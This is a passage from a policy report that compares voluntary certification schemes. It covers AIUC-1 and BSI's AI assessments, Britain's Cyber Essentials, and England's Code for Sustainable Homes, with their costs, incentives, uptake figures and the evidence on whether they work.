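In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that providers already listed on STAR could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries if they held the certificate. The mark makes the certificate easier for buyers to find and places it next to the provider's other credentials, but it involves no further testing of the agent. The Alliance also helped write AIUC-1, so its recognition of the certificate is not independent.

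### BSI's schemes for AI products

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three more assessments that BSI launched in October 2026. They cover different subjects and are not successive tiers.

| Assessment | What BSI examines | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, quality controls and, where relevant, models and data | Preparation for the EU's legal assessment, for now |
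| Applications of large language models | Accuracy, consistency, relevance and toxic output | An independent evaluation |
| AI risk management for one product | How well the company identifies and controls the product's risks | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |

The second is the most relevant to small builders because BSI tests the finished application, including the builder's own data, instructions and filters. So a company can learn how its chatbot performs without access to the inside of the model. The biometric service is a pilot because BSI does not yet have the official status it needs to issue the certificates the AI Act requires.

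BSI, which sells external validation, cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. The survey doesn't show that they would pay more for such tools.

### What certification costs a small firm and a large one

Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 certification cost breakdown* estimates that a company with 50 to 200 employees needs $85,000 to $150,000 and 4 to 12 months to get its first certificate. These figures are only a rough guide, because Elevate Consult sells help with certification and gives the wrong month for the standard's publication. They imply a cost of very roughly $750 to $1,700 per employee, with smaller companies paying more per employee.

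A firm of ten would probably pay less in total, but much of the work does not shrink with the firm. It still has to meet nearly all of the same obligations. Suppose each of the 159 takes four hours of staff time in a ten-person firm, and ten times as long in a large vendor with more products and departments. With invented figures for fees, revenue and wages, the comparison looks like this:

| | Ten-person firm | Large vendor |
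|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $1.5 million | $1 billion |
| Fees and consultants | $40,000 | $500,000 |
| Staff time | 636 hours | 6,360 hours |
| Cost of staff time at $75 an hour | $47,700 | $477,000 |
| Total | $87,700 | $977,000 |
| Total as a share of annual revenue | 5.8% | 0.1% |

The large vendor pays eleven times as much as the small firm, but the small firm pays about sixty times as large a share of its revenue. The small firm also loses one of its ten employees for about 16 weeks. If it keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs, it needs about $125,000 in extra sales to recover the money, not counting the yearly surveillance audits. One large customer that insists on the certificate could easily bring in that much. Without such a customer, the firm would do better to spend the money on its product.

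AIUC-1 takes less time than ISO/IEC 42001. Fin estimates 4 to 10 weeks and the Cloud Security Alliance 4 to 8. *What is AIUC-1*, by the consultancy CompliancePoint, estimates 5 to 10 weeks for a company that already has some AI governance. An employee who spent half of each week on it for eight weeks would use 160 hours, a quarter of the time assumed for ISO/IEC 42001. Prices are harder to find, which is a problem for a small firm deciding whether to apply.

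The balance between small and large firms may also differ, because AIUC-1 covers agents rather than the whole organisation. A ten-person firm with one agent can certify everything it sells in a single audit, while a vendor with twenty agents must widen the audit's scope or leave some agents uncertified. But the quarterly tests require ongoing work. If a new version of the underlying model makes an agent easier to manipulate, a small builder must fix the agent without any control over the model.

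CEPA expects that many companies will want both the ISO certificate and the new European standard, and that small vendors may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors for each. AIUC-1 would be a third certification to pay for. Sensiba argues that combining audits saves effort because the schemes overlap on governance and data security, which is plausible, though Sensiba sells both audits.

### AIUC's conflict of interest

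AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, citing an argument by Zack Korman, considers the resulting incentives the most important concern about the scheme. AIUC could gain from being lenient, because an easier standard would attract more applicants and an easier test would let more of them pass, each a potential insurance customer.

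Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the agencies gave inflated ratings. The outside auditors are only a partial safeguard, because the vendor chooses its auditor and can switch next time. Auditors also need AIUC's accreditation to stay in the business, which could discourage them from criticising its tests.

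ISO/IEC 42001 separates these roles better. The standard's owner does not certify anyone, and independent accreditation bodies check the certifiers. But the company still pays its certifier, so part of the problem remains. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds that AI auditing in general lacks the conditions for independence, including disclosure of conflicts of interest and fair rotation of audit firms.

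AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they will have to pay for losses caused by any dangerous agent they certify and insure. This is a serious argument, because credit rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to compensate investors when bonds they had rated highly went bad. An insurer also learns from claims which failures are common and expensive, and can use that to improve the tests. American nuclear insurers have long had a similar interest in how safely plants operate.

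How far the reply succeeds depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Let *F* be the profit from certifying a weak agent, *s* the chance that its owner buys insurance, *r* the share of the risk that AIUC keeps instead of passing it to other insurers, and *L* the extra loss to expect from that agent. AIUC has a financial reason to refuse the certificate when

*s × r × L > F*.

Suppose the profit is $30,000 and the extra expected loss is $200,000. If every certified company bought insurance and AIUC kept all the risk, AIUC would earn more by being strict. If one company in five bought insurance and AIUC kept half the risk, the expected loss would be $20,000, and AIUC would profit from issuing the certificate. With the real figures, either choice could be more profitable. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing how many certified agents it insures and how much of the risk it keeps.

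AIUC would also have reason to be careful because its reputation could suffer, whether or not it had insured the agent. However, insurance covers only the losses listed in the policy. If an agent treats some job applicants unfairly and none of them finds out, there may never be a claim. AIUC therefore has more reason to be strict about harms that are visible and costly to its customers than about the harms its society domain is supposed to address.

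The conflict of interest could be fixed if a separate accreditation body approved the auditors and a laboratory with no stake in the insurance ran the tests. The AICPA partnership might help with the auditors, because accountants have professional rules on independence, but it would not by itself separate AIUC's testing from its insurance.

### Whether certified companies have fewer incidents

No published study appears to link either certificate to fewer AI incidents. Research on ISO/IEC 42001 so far mostly concerns how companies implement it. Adams's *Lessons from businesses adopting the world's first AI Management System standard* introduces 16 in-depth interviews that BSI held with early adopters. Interviews can show which requirements companies found useful or difficult, but not whether their AI systems caused less harm. A clean surveillance audit, such as the one AWS passed, is evidence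 that a company still follows the standard, not that the standard prevents incidents.

Potoski and Prakash's result for ISO 14001, another management system standard, gives some reason for optimism, but they had official records of legal compliance. No equivalent record exists for most AI agents, and a certified company that monitors its agents well may report more incidents than a careless one simply because it notices more of them.

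The number of certified agents is also far too small for a convincing comparison. Suppose 2% of uncertified companies have a serious incident each year and certification cuts that to 1%. A study would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would also have to account for careful companies probably being more likely to apply.

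AIUC may eventually have the best data, because insurance claims record which agents failed and what the failures cost. But if it insures only certified agents, it will have no claims data on uncertified agents for comparison. It could still check whether agents that barely passed its tests later caused more losses than those that passed easily.

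## Cyber Essentials in the United Kingdom

Cyber Essentials is the British government's certificate for basic computer security. It began in June 2014, certifiers now issue more than 46,000 certificates a year, and the government has commissioned two evaluations. This makes it possible to study who joins and what changes afterwards, which can't be done for AI agents because too few hold certificates. Most of the firms that could join Cyber Essentials have fewer than ten staff, as is probably true of companies that build AI agents.

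### The five controls and the two tiers

The scheme began when industry asked GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which security measures mattered most. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, investigators had looked into attacks on several large organisations and found that one or more of five controls would have stopped them. The NCSC, or National Cyber Security Centre, is the part of GCHQ that owns the scheme. The five controls are:

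- firewalls, which block unwanted connections from the internet
- secure configuration, which means setting up devices to run only the services they need
- user access control, which gives each person only the access their job requires
- malware protection, which stops malicious or untrusted software from running
- security update management, which fixes known flaws in software and devices.

Outside experts suggested many more controls, but the scheme's designers kept to five because each addition would have made certification harder and more expensive. The controls protect against common attacks that use publicly available tools, but a skilled attacker targeting a particular victim may still get through.

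The two levels of Cyber Essentials require the same five controls but provide different levels of assurance. For the standard certificate, an organisation completes an online questionnaire and its board signs off the answers. An outside assessor then reviews the answers but does not test the organisation's computers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor tests a sample of the computers. Both certificates last 12 months.

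The Federation of Small Businesses, the CBI (a large employers' group) and several insurers backed the scheme at its launch, according to *Cyber Essentials scheme*, a government overview. Since 2020 the company IASME has been the NCSC's only delivery partner, replacing a group of five. It licenses about 380 certification bodies, which assess applicants and often advise them too. *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* (2023), commissioned by what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 36% of the certification bodies surveyed had little or no confidence that certification bodies all applied the scheme consistently.

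Only 1.1% of applicants for the standard certificate fail. This could mean that firms fix their weaknesses before applying, which is what the scheme is for, or that the questionnaire is too easy to pass. The evaluators heard anecdotal reports of weak assessments and recommended better protection against applicants who give false answers.

### Growth since 2014

*Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a record 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, made up of 46,245 standard certificates and 15,185 Plus certificates. A firm must earn the standard certificate before it can get Plus, so the total counts every Plus holder twice. The number of standard certificates is a better measure of how many organisations take part, and the total is a third higher.

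| Period | Standard | Plus | Plus as a share of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to February 2015 | 333 | 72 | 22% |
| Year to May 2023 | 27,027 | 8,407 | 31% |
| Year to February 2024 | 31,294 | 9,905 | 32% |
| Year to March 2025 | 37,298 | 11,950 | 32% |
| Year to June 2026 | 46,245 | 15,185 | 33% |

The earliest figures come from BIS (2015), then the business department. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the process evaluation and DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which describe them as numbers of certified organisations.

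Records for the years between are patchy. Ministers told Parliament that certifiers had issued 6,363 certificates by May 2017 but warned that the counting method had changed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2019) gives a total of 26,712 by April 2019. An NCSC list of milestones puts the 2019 total at over 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with the minister's April figure because certifiers were then issuing only about 15,000 a year.

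The number of standard certificates has nevertheless grown steadily. It rose by about 20% in the latest year, and the most recent quarter, April to June 2026, added 11,642.

### Uptake by size of firm

*Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis by the security company CyberSmart, divides the official certificate counts by the number of private businesses with employees. On that basis, about 52% of large employers hold a certificate, compared with 1.4% of micro firms, which have fewer than ten staff.

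The quarterly counts in CyberSmart's analysis add up to within two certificates of the NCSC's own total for the year to March 2025. The denominator, a count of businesses, is more questionable because it leaves out councils, universities and charities, whose certificates are included in the total. This makes uptake look too high. The count also leaves out businesses with no employees. The last column of this table instead uses the counts of all organisations in DSIT's 2024 evaluation. Those counts date from 2023, so the results are approximate.

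| Employees | Standard certificates, year to June 2026 | Share of private employers | Share of all organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| All sizes | 46,245 | 3.3% | 0.8% |

Uptake among large organisations is therefore probably nearer 40% than 52%. Even 40% may be too high, because both columns count each certificate as a separate organisation. The official series, *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024), counts certificates, and a large organisation can hold several for different parts of its network.

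In a government survey in summer 2025, 30% of medium and large businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, according to Computer Weekly's *Government wages cyber campaign as half the UK's SMEs are breached* (2026). CyberSmart's method gives about 25%, based on certificates issued in the year to June 2025. The survey is a rough check on that estimate, because some of the firms surveyed may follow the rules without a certificate or wrongly believe that they follow them.

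The gap between large and small firms appears on all of these measures and is closing very slowly. Uptake among micro firms rose from 0.99% of private employers in the year to June 2024 to 1.44% in the year to June 2026. Uptake grew proportionally faster than among large employers, but at the same growth rate micro firms would take about ten more years to reach 10%.

### Why firms join, and the role of government contracts

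Soon after the launch, central government began to require the certificate for contracts that involve sensitive or personal information or certain IT products and services. Both evaluations, carried out by the consultancy Pye Tait, identify this requirement as the main driver of uptake. The first surveyed 528 current and 47 former holders in early 2023, and 34% gave a public sector contract as their single main reason for first joining. The second surveyed 606 current and former holders in late 2023, and 35% named a contract requirement.

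Contracts mattered for firms of every size, but small and large firms differed in their other motives. In the first survey, only 10% of micro firms joined mainly to improve their own security, compared with 28% of large organisations. Many micro firms seem to have sought the certificate mainly to qualify for government work.

On application forms, by contrast, government contracts were the stated reason for only about 11% of standard certificates in the year to June 2026, and commercial contracts for 12%. The most common reason, at 40%, was to give customers confidence. One likely explanation is that the evaluators asked why firms first joined, while applicants state a reason every year and most are renewing. A firm might join to win a government contract and later renew because its other customers now expect the certificate. Some firms that choose "confidence" may also be responding to a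 strong hint from an important customer that it wants to see a certificate, which the form does not record.

The first evaluation included a small telephone survey of 74 organisations that had never joined the scheme. Of these, 58% said they would consider getting the certificate if a contract they wanted required it, but 64% had never heard of the scheme before the call.

Low awareness seriously limits uptake. In the government's 2022 cyber security breaches survey, 62% of large businesses and 49% of medium ones knew of Cyber Essentials, but only 16% of businesses overall did, because most businesses are very small. The overall figure has since fallen to 12%, according to ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026). Even if every business that knew of the scheme joined it, about seven in eight businesses would remain uncertified.

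Cost is another obstacle. For the first evaluation, certificate holders were asked for the full cost of getting certified, including the fee, staff time and new equipment.

| Size of organisation | Average cost of certification | Staff days for each renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | £1,894 | 4 |
| Small | £4,741 | 6 |
| Medium | £6,267 | 10 |
| Large | £31,459 | 23 |

Micro firms paid more per employee than large organisations, which paid about 17 times as much in total but have at least 27 times as many staff. Micro firms also had less expertise. In 76% of certified micro firms the owner or manager handled the certificate, while 84% of large organisations gave the job to a security or IT specialist. For large organisations, old equipment scattered across a big network can be very expensive to replace.

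### Whether certified firms are safer

There is good technical evidence that the five controls work. In a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, cited in DSIT's 2024 evaluation, the controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, they fully dealt with 69% of the weaknesses and partly dealt with another 29%. These studies concern the controls themselves, which a firm can apply without buying a certificate. In the government's 2023 breaches survey, 20% of businesses said they had all five in place, far more than were certified.

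The most quoted evidence for the certificate is insurance claims data. In 2022 data, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than those with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The NCSC now puts the difference at 92%. A government press release, DSIT's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, presents the newer figure as "proving it works".

It doesn't prove this, because firms choose whether to get certified, and careful firms are probably more likely to do so. Some invented numbers show how large the effect of self-selection could be. Suppose that 0.4% of careful firms and 2.4% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that the certificate changes nothing. If every certified firm is careful and only a fifth of uncertified firms are, the claim rate among uncertified firms is

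*0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 2.4% = 2.0%*.

Certified firms would then make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect. The certificate may well cause part of the real difference, but the comparison cannot show how much.

Holders' own answers suggest that self-selection matters. The 2024 evaluation asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they would have adopted each of the five controls without the scheme, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. These ratings may partly reflect overconfidence, since several holders told interviewers that the process had exposed weaknesses they didn't know about. One large business discovered 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, and its representative said that nobody would otherwise have been tracking them.

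The comparison group in the 2024 evaluation does not solve the problem. Pye Tait surveyed 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, but did not match them to similar certified ones. Only 6% of the organisations it telephoned took part. It reached certificate holders mainly through their certification bodies, some of which may not have passed on the invitation. Almost every organisation in both groups (96% of holders and 94% of the others) said it took cyber security seriously, so these answers barely distinguish careful organisations from careless ones.

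Counting reported attacks could mislead in the opposite direction. An earlier study by the research firm Britain Thinks found that 50% of certified organisations knew of an attempted attack in the past year, compared with 24% of uncertified ones. Better monitoring could explain the difference, as with AI agents.

Better evidence would come from firms that had no choice about joining. The wealth manager St James's Place asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reports about 80% fewer security incidents. Because the request went to the whole network, the group was not limited to careful firms that chose to certify. But the company has not published a comparison with a similar network over the same period, and it may have made other security improvements at the same time.

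### Whether firms move up to Plus

About a third of organisations with a standard certificate also hold Cyber Essentials Plus, including 50% of large employers and 28% of micro firms. The overall proportion was about 22% for certificates issued up to April 2019, and has risen by less than two percentage points since the year to May 2023.

Most firms that get the standard certificate do not move up to Plus. Of the current holders surveyed in early 2023, 64% had only ever held the standard certificate, 16% had always held Plus, and most of the rest had moved from the standard certificate to Plus. Large organisations were more likely to move up, while 80% of micro firms had only ever held the standard certificate.

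The most common reason for not upgrading to Plus, given by 65% of standard holders, was that they saw no obvious business need for it. About a third said it took too much time, and about a third said it cost too much. Both tiers require the same controls, so a firm that upgrades mainly gains stronger proof of what it has already declared. That proof is worth paying for if a customer demands it, and 46% of the firms that chose Plus cited a public sector contract.

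Testing can still improve a firm's security. When Marl International, a lighting manufacturer in Cumbria, first answered the questionnaire, it found that it already met about 90% of the requirements. It later moved up to Cyber Essentials Plus, and its IT manager said the outside assessment revealed problems the company could then fix. A firm that stays at the standard level may never learn of such problems.

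Most holders renew their certificates. CyberSmart estimates the renewal rate by dividing each quarter's renewals by all certificates issued in the same quarter a year earlier. This rate has stayed between 85% and 90%, and the latest quarter was at the bottom of that range. The calculation does not follow individual firms, but if each firm had an 88% chance of renewing every year, about half would still be certified after five years.

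The 47 former holders in the 2023 survey most often blamed changing requirements (28%), followed by expense (23%) and time (19%). The NCSC updates the requirements every year to keep up with attackers, but the changes make it harder for firms to renew. In April 2026, for example, it began requiring firms to turn on multi-factor authentication, an extra check at login, in every cloud service that offers it.

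### Targets and supply chains

The government wants more organisations to join but does not appear to have published a numerical target for national uptake. The NCSC's brochure calls for "significant growth" without giving a figure, so 46,245 certificates cannot be judged a success or a failure by the government's own standard.

The Ministry of Defence has set a more specific adoption target for its suppliers, many of which depend on its business. According to Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026), the ministry has asked all its industry partners to reach Level 0 of a separate defence certificate by 31 December 2026. That level includes Cyber Essentials for the business-critical systems it covers.

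The government is now trying to get private buyers to apply similar pressure. These buyers have made little use of the scheme so far. In the 2024 evaluation, only 16% of certificate holders required it of their own suppliers, although another third were considering it. In December 2025 the NCSC published a guide for large companies, available through its *Secure your supply chain*. In the guide, the NCSC asks senior leaders to have their suppliers audited and to decide which ones must hold the certificate (Rowe, *Supply Chain Playbook*).

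The *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) is a public pledge that gives signatories two months to register for a tool that checks which suppliers are certified. They must also audit their whole supply chain and present the results to the board. But the *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack* allows a "risk-based approach" to requiring the certificate. A board can exempt suppliers if it gets enough assurance in other ways, so a company could keep the pledge without prompting any supplier to get certified.

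ITPro's *UK's Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up* lists Deloitte, Accenture UK and Vodafone among the early signatories. By November there were more than 230 signatories, according to Entrepreneur UK's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*. The latest certificate figures end in June 2026, so they can't yet show whether the signatories' suppliers are getting certified.

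techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026) describes £9.4 million in subsidies that the government added in November 2026. Of this, £2.4 million pays for a 75% discount on new certificates for small and medium-sized firms until March 2027. The other £7 million funds free certificates and help from an adviser for selected suppliers of the signatories until March 2029.

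The discount brings the fee down to between £80 and £125 before tax, which implies a saving of £240 to £375 per firm. If all the money went on discounts, it would subsidise roughly 6,400 to 10,000 certificates. Even if 10,000 micro firms used the discount and none would have got certified otherwise, uptake among micro firms with employees would rise only from 1.4% to about 2.3%.

The discount also applies only to the fee. A saving of £240 is about an eighth of the £1,894 that micro firms reported spending in total, most of which went on items such as staff time and equipment. The grant for suppliers may do more for each firm because it comes with expert help and the firm has a large customer that wants it to join.

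## England's Code for Sustainable Homes

The Code for Sustainable Homes was a voluntary six-level rating for new houses and flats. It took effect in April 2007, and assessors used it in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The British government planned to write the energy standards of three levels into law, one each in 2010, 2013 and 2016. It withdrew the Code in March 2015 and dropped the 2016 target soon after the general election in May.

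### How a home got its level

Assessors rated each home in nine categories, including energy, water, materials and ecology. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Code for Sustainable Homes Technical Guide* (2010) lists 107 credits, weighted by category. An energy credit was worth about 1.17 points out of 100, and a materials credit 0.30. To reach each level, a home had to score enough points and meet some minimum requirements.

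| Level | Points | Cut in carbon emissions beyond the 2010 building regulations | Maximum indoor water use per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | None | 120 litres |
| 2 | 48 | None | 120 litres |
| 3 | 57 | None | 105 litres |
| 4 | 68 | 25% | 105 litres |
| 5 | 84 | 100% | 80 litres |
| 6 | 90 | Zero net emissions, including from appliances | 80 litres |

A home's weakest result on the minimum requirements limited its level. For example, a home with 70 points and a 25% cut in emissions, enough for Level 4, would get only Level 2 if its expected water use was 110 litres, because Level 3 allowed no more than 105 litres. Builders therefore could not use the credits for a bicycle store or a home office to make up for wasted water or energy. *Knowledge and Attitudes of Small Builders Toward Sustainable Homes in the UK* (Sun, Geelhoed and colleagues, 2015) roughly equates Level 5 with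 a LEED Platinum certificate.

The check had two stages. An assessor first examined the detailed plans, and the home received an interim certificate. The assessor later compared the finished home with the plans, and the home received a final certificate. Builders could skip the first stage, but then they might discover a weakness only when it was expensive to fix.

The assessor had to visit every site at least once, but did not have to inspect every home. A senior manager at the developer signed a letter confirming which homes matched those the assessor had seen. The organisations that licensed assessors gave every report a basic administrative check and regularly audited some in more depth. The developer chose the assessor, who also advised on how to reach the desired level, so assessors were partly checking the results of their own advice.

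### The timetable to 2016

The government confirmed its dates in July 2007, in the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Building a Greener Future* (2007).

| Year | Planned cut in emissions from the 2006 regulations | Equivalent energy standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25% | Level 3 |
| 2013 | 44% | Level 4 |
| 2016 | Zero carbon | Level 6 |

Only the Code's energy standards would become law this way, while its requirements on materials and ecology would stay voluntary. A builder that met the Level 4 energy standard early would be ready for 2013. Builders had more than eight years to prepare for the last step, compared with four weeks for the first deadlines under the White House Accord.

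The industry publicly supported the plan. The housing minister and the head of the Home Builders Federation, the main trade association, jointly chaired a taskforce on the obstacles to it. In August 2007 more than 100 organisations, including the large builders Barratt, Persimmon and Taylor Wimpey, signed the Home Builders Federation's *2016 Commitment* (2007), a statement of intent with no legal force. The government also offered relief from stamp duty, a tax on buying property, for zero carbon homes.

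The government overstated support for the dates. It said in its policy statement that a large majority of those it consulted thought the 2016 timetable was achievable, but according to figures in the same document, 39% called the targets achievable, 13% called them unachievable and 16% wanted stricter ones.

### Certificates by level and year

The official *Code for Sustainable Homes Statistics* (2015) count interim and final certificates separately. Final certificates are the better measure because a builder may change a design, or never build it, after receiving an interim certificate.

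| Year from April | Levels 0 to 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 1 | 58 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 65 |
| 2009–10 | 158 | 4,326 | 290 | 37 | 7 | 4,818 |
| 2010–11 | 301 | 18,208 | 1,579 | 62 | 24 | 20,174 |
| 2011–12 | 675 | 32,384 | 6,299 | 136 | 111 | 39,605 |
| 2012–13 | 769 | 36,150 | 9,642 | 268 | 91 | 46,920 |
| 2013–14 | 833 | 31,823 | 12,459 | 55 | 14 | 45,184 |
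| April to December 2014 | 902 | 28,313 | 11,744 | 67 | 59 | 41,085 |
| All | 3,639 | 151,262 | 42,017 | 627 | 306 | 197,851 |

The slow start is unsurprising because a Code home took 18 months to two years to design and build, according to the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Code for Sustainable Homes* (2015). Only 933 certificates, or 0.5% of the total, were for Levels 5 and 6, the top two levels. Level 4's share rose from 6% of certificates in 2009–10 to 29% in the last nine months of 2014.

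More than three-quarters of homes were at Level 3, which became less demanding over time. Under the 2010 version of the Code, a Level 3 home still had to save water and earn enough points, but it did not have to cut carbon emissions more than building regulations already required.

Builders often earned those points with easy measures. BRE's *Code for Sustainable Homes*, an analysis by the company that managed the scheme, covers about 105,000 finished homes. On average, these homes earned nearly all the credits for drying space and for a guide to using the home, but only about two of the nine for a well-insulated and airtight structure.

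### Homes that had to meet a level

No national law required private builders to reach any level. A home could instead have a "nil-rating" certificate, which meant that nobody had assessed it (Premier Guarantee, *Technical Manual*). In practice, many builders had less choice, because the government used the Code to set standards for social housing and local councils could require a level through the planning system. For these reasons, *Streamlining or watering down?* (Greenwood, Congreve and King, 2017) calls the Code "quasi mandatory".

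The statistics record whether a home was public or private, but not why the builder had it certified. Public sector homes received 133,507 of the final certificates, or 67%. This is a rough estimate of how many homes had to meet a level as a condition of public funding, although some may have exceeded it by choice. The other 64,344 certificates went to private homes, so builders certified at most that many private homes voluntarily. The true number is probably much lower, since Greenwood and colleagues cite a report in which 48% of recent local plans set energy standards by reference to the Code or to BREEAM, a similar rating for other buildings.

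*Zero carbon homes* (Heffernan, Pan and colleagues, 2015) shows how much the requirements mattered. Private homes made up about 76% of all new homes but only 18% of those with a final certificate. On those figures, a public sector home was about fourteen times as likely to be certified as a private one.

The private share of certificates later grew from 8% of those issued up to March 2010 to 48% of those issued in the last nine months of 2014. Builders may have become keener on the Code, or more councils may have started to require it. Either way, voluntary action produced few homes at the top level. Only 67 private homes reached Level 6 in nearly eight years, and some of those may also have been subject to planning conditions.

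### What large and small builders said

Large builders knew about the target early. For *Feasibility of zero carbon homes in England by 2016*, Osmani and O'Reilly (2009) sent a questionnaire to the 100 largest house builders in England, received 41 replies, and interviewed senior managers at eight of the companies. Just over half the respondents had a sustainability policy and another 29% were writing one, but only 12% always included renewable energy in their projects.

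The large builders rated what drove them towards zero carbon homes on a scale from 1 to 5. Legislation received the highest average, 3.89, and financial factors the lowest, 3.22. In Heffernan and colleagues' summary, the obstacles included an unclear definition of zero carbon, a lack of cost data, little confidence in new technologies, weak demand from buyers and reluctance to change standard designs. The builders thought a swift and realistic strategy could overcome these obstacles.

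Sun and colleagues interviewed eight small builders. All eight knew about the energy rules in the building regulations, but several had never heard of the Code and the others knew little about it. The researchers then invited nearly 4,000 small builders, all customers of one software company, to take an online survey, and about 2% (76) gave valid replies. Builders who ignored the survey probably cared less about the subject, so awareness across the trade may have been lower than among those who replied. Many small builders mainly repair and extend existing houses, to which the Code did not apply.

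The supply chain had improved by 2014 and 2015, when Greenwood and colleagues carried out 70 interviews with developers, designers, planners and others. Many designers and developers now considered solar panels reliable, though heat pumps and wood-fuelled heating still worried them. Skilled workers were scarce in many of the trades and professions involved. The "performance gap" had replaced cost as the most common concern, meaning that finished homes often performed worse than their designs predicted. A Code certificate gave limited protection against this, because the assessor checked what the builder had installed but did not measure the residents' energy use.

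Demand from buyers stayed weak. Most cared more about schools and local amenities, and surveyors valuing new homes did not have to take lower energy bills into account. Greenwood and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which only 12% of recent or prospective movers said a home's energy certificate had influenced them. A private builder that went beyond the law therefore had little hope of charging more.

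### The extra cost

The government's published estimates cover the steps in the regulations but omit the Code's other requirements, so they understate the cost of a full Code rating.

| Energy standard | Year of estimate | Extra building cost |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 (2010 step) | 2007 | About 3% above the 2006 regulations |
| Level 4 (2013 step) | 2007 | About 5% above the 2006 regulations |
| Level 6 (2016 step) | 2007 | 1% to 19%, depending on how much clean energy the site had to supply |

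The 2016 slides *The future of policy and standards for low and zero carbon homes*, by Greenwood and Congreve, give the cost of going from the 2013 regulations to zero carbon as £2,300 to £2,500 for a flat, £3,700 to £4,700 for a semi-detached house and £6,700 to £7,500 for a detached one. By then the government had made the zero carbon standard easier to meet, and technology had become cheaper. A 2013 study cited by Greenwood and colleagues found that the extra cost of Levels 5 and 6 had fallen by 40% to 50%.

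### The changing definition of zero carbon

In 2007 a zero carbon home had to have no net emissions over a year from any energy use, including cooking and appliances. The clean energy had to come from the development itself or through a physical connection to it. Some respondents to the consultation wanted to leave out appliances. The government called this an "unacceptable watering down" and refused, because appliances accounted for 40% to 50% of the energy used in new homes.

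Two changes then weakened the definition. In 2009 the government introduced "allowable solutions", which let builders pay for carbon savings elsewhere. In the 2011 Budget a new government removed cooking and appliances from the standard. Heffernan and colleagues estimate that the two changes lowered the on-site requirement from Level 6 to between Levels 4 and 5.

There was a good case for the first change. A small city plot may have no room for enough solar panels, and paying for savings elsewhere can cut more carbon for the same money. In 2007, about 70% of respondents to the relevant question wanted to allow such payments in some circumstances.

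A greater problem for builders was that the government never finished the definition of zero carbon. Before the 2010 election, Grant Shapps, who became housing minister, had promised to confirm it "within weeks". In December 2010 he announced that the government was on track, according to *Next steps on the road to zero carbon* (2010). But it had still not decided how much carbon builders had to save on site or how they would pay for the rest, so companies preparing for 2016 could not know which designs would comply.

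### Why doubts about the date mattered

The government had expected the new standards to do little harm to house building. In modelling it commissioned, a 20% rise in building costs reduced the supply of new homes by less than 1%, partly because builders would pay less for land. This result depended on the changes being gradual and predictable.

Builders buy land years before they build on it, so their bids depend on whether they believe the date. Suppose a builder could afford £50,000 for a plot under the existing rules, and zero carbon would add £10,000 to the cost of the home. If the builder thinks the rule will take effect with probability *p*, the most it can bid without expecting a loss is

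*£50,000 − p × £10,000*.

A builder that is 90% sure the rule will take effect can bid £41,000 for the plot, and will lose to one that puts the chance at 30% and can bid £47,000. If the rule then takes effect, the winner has paid £7,000 too much and has a strong reason to lobby against it. A successful campaign would prove the winner's doubts right.

These figures are invented, but some of the people Greenwood and colleagues interviewed did complain that uncertainty over the policy made it harder to negotiate land prices. Others said it discouraged them from developing better working practices. Many interviewees cared more about a clear and consistent direction than about the exact level of the standard.

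### The exemption for small sites

In 2014 the government announced that small sites would not have to meet the full standard. Its reasons were that fewer small firms were building homes, that small sites cost more per home to develop, and that extra rules might make some of those sites unviable.

The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Next steps to zero carbon homes* (2015) sets out the final version, from March 2015, of an exemption for small sites. Builders on sites with up to 10 homes and no more than 1,000 square metres of floor space would still have to meet the minimum energy standard on site but would not have to pay for carbon savings elsewhere. The government planned to review the exemption after three years.

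The government considered exempting small companies instead of small sites, but decided that building inspectors could check a site's size much more easily than a company's, especially when so much work goes to subcontractors. As a result, a large developer could use the exemption on a small site, but a small builder could not use it on a 12-home site.

Of the 117 people and organisations that responded to the consultation, 35% opposed any exemption, even though the government had not asked whether there should be one. Some feared that developers would split large sites into small ones, and the government promised rules against this. The best objection was that the exemption excused small sites from allowable solutions, the part of the standard already meant to make it affordable for sites where zero carbon was difficult.

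### The end of the Code and the target

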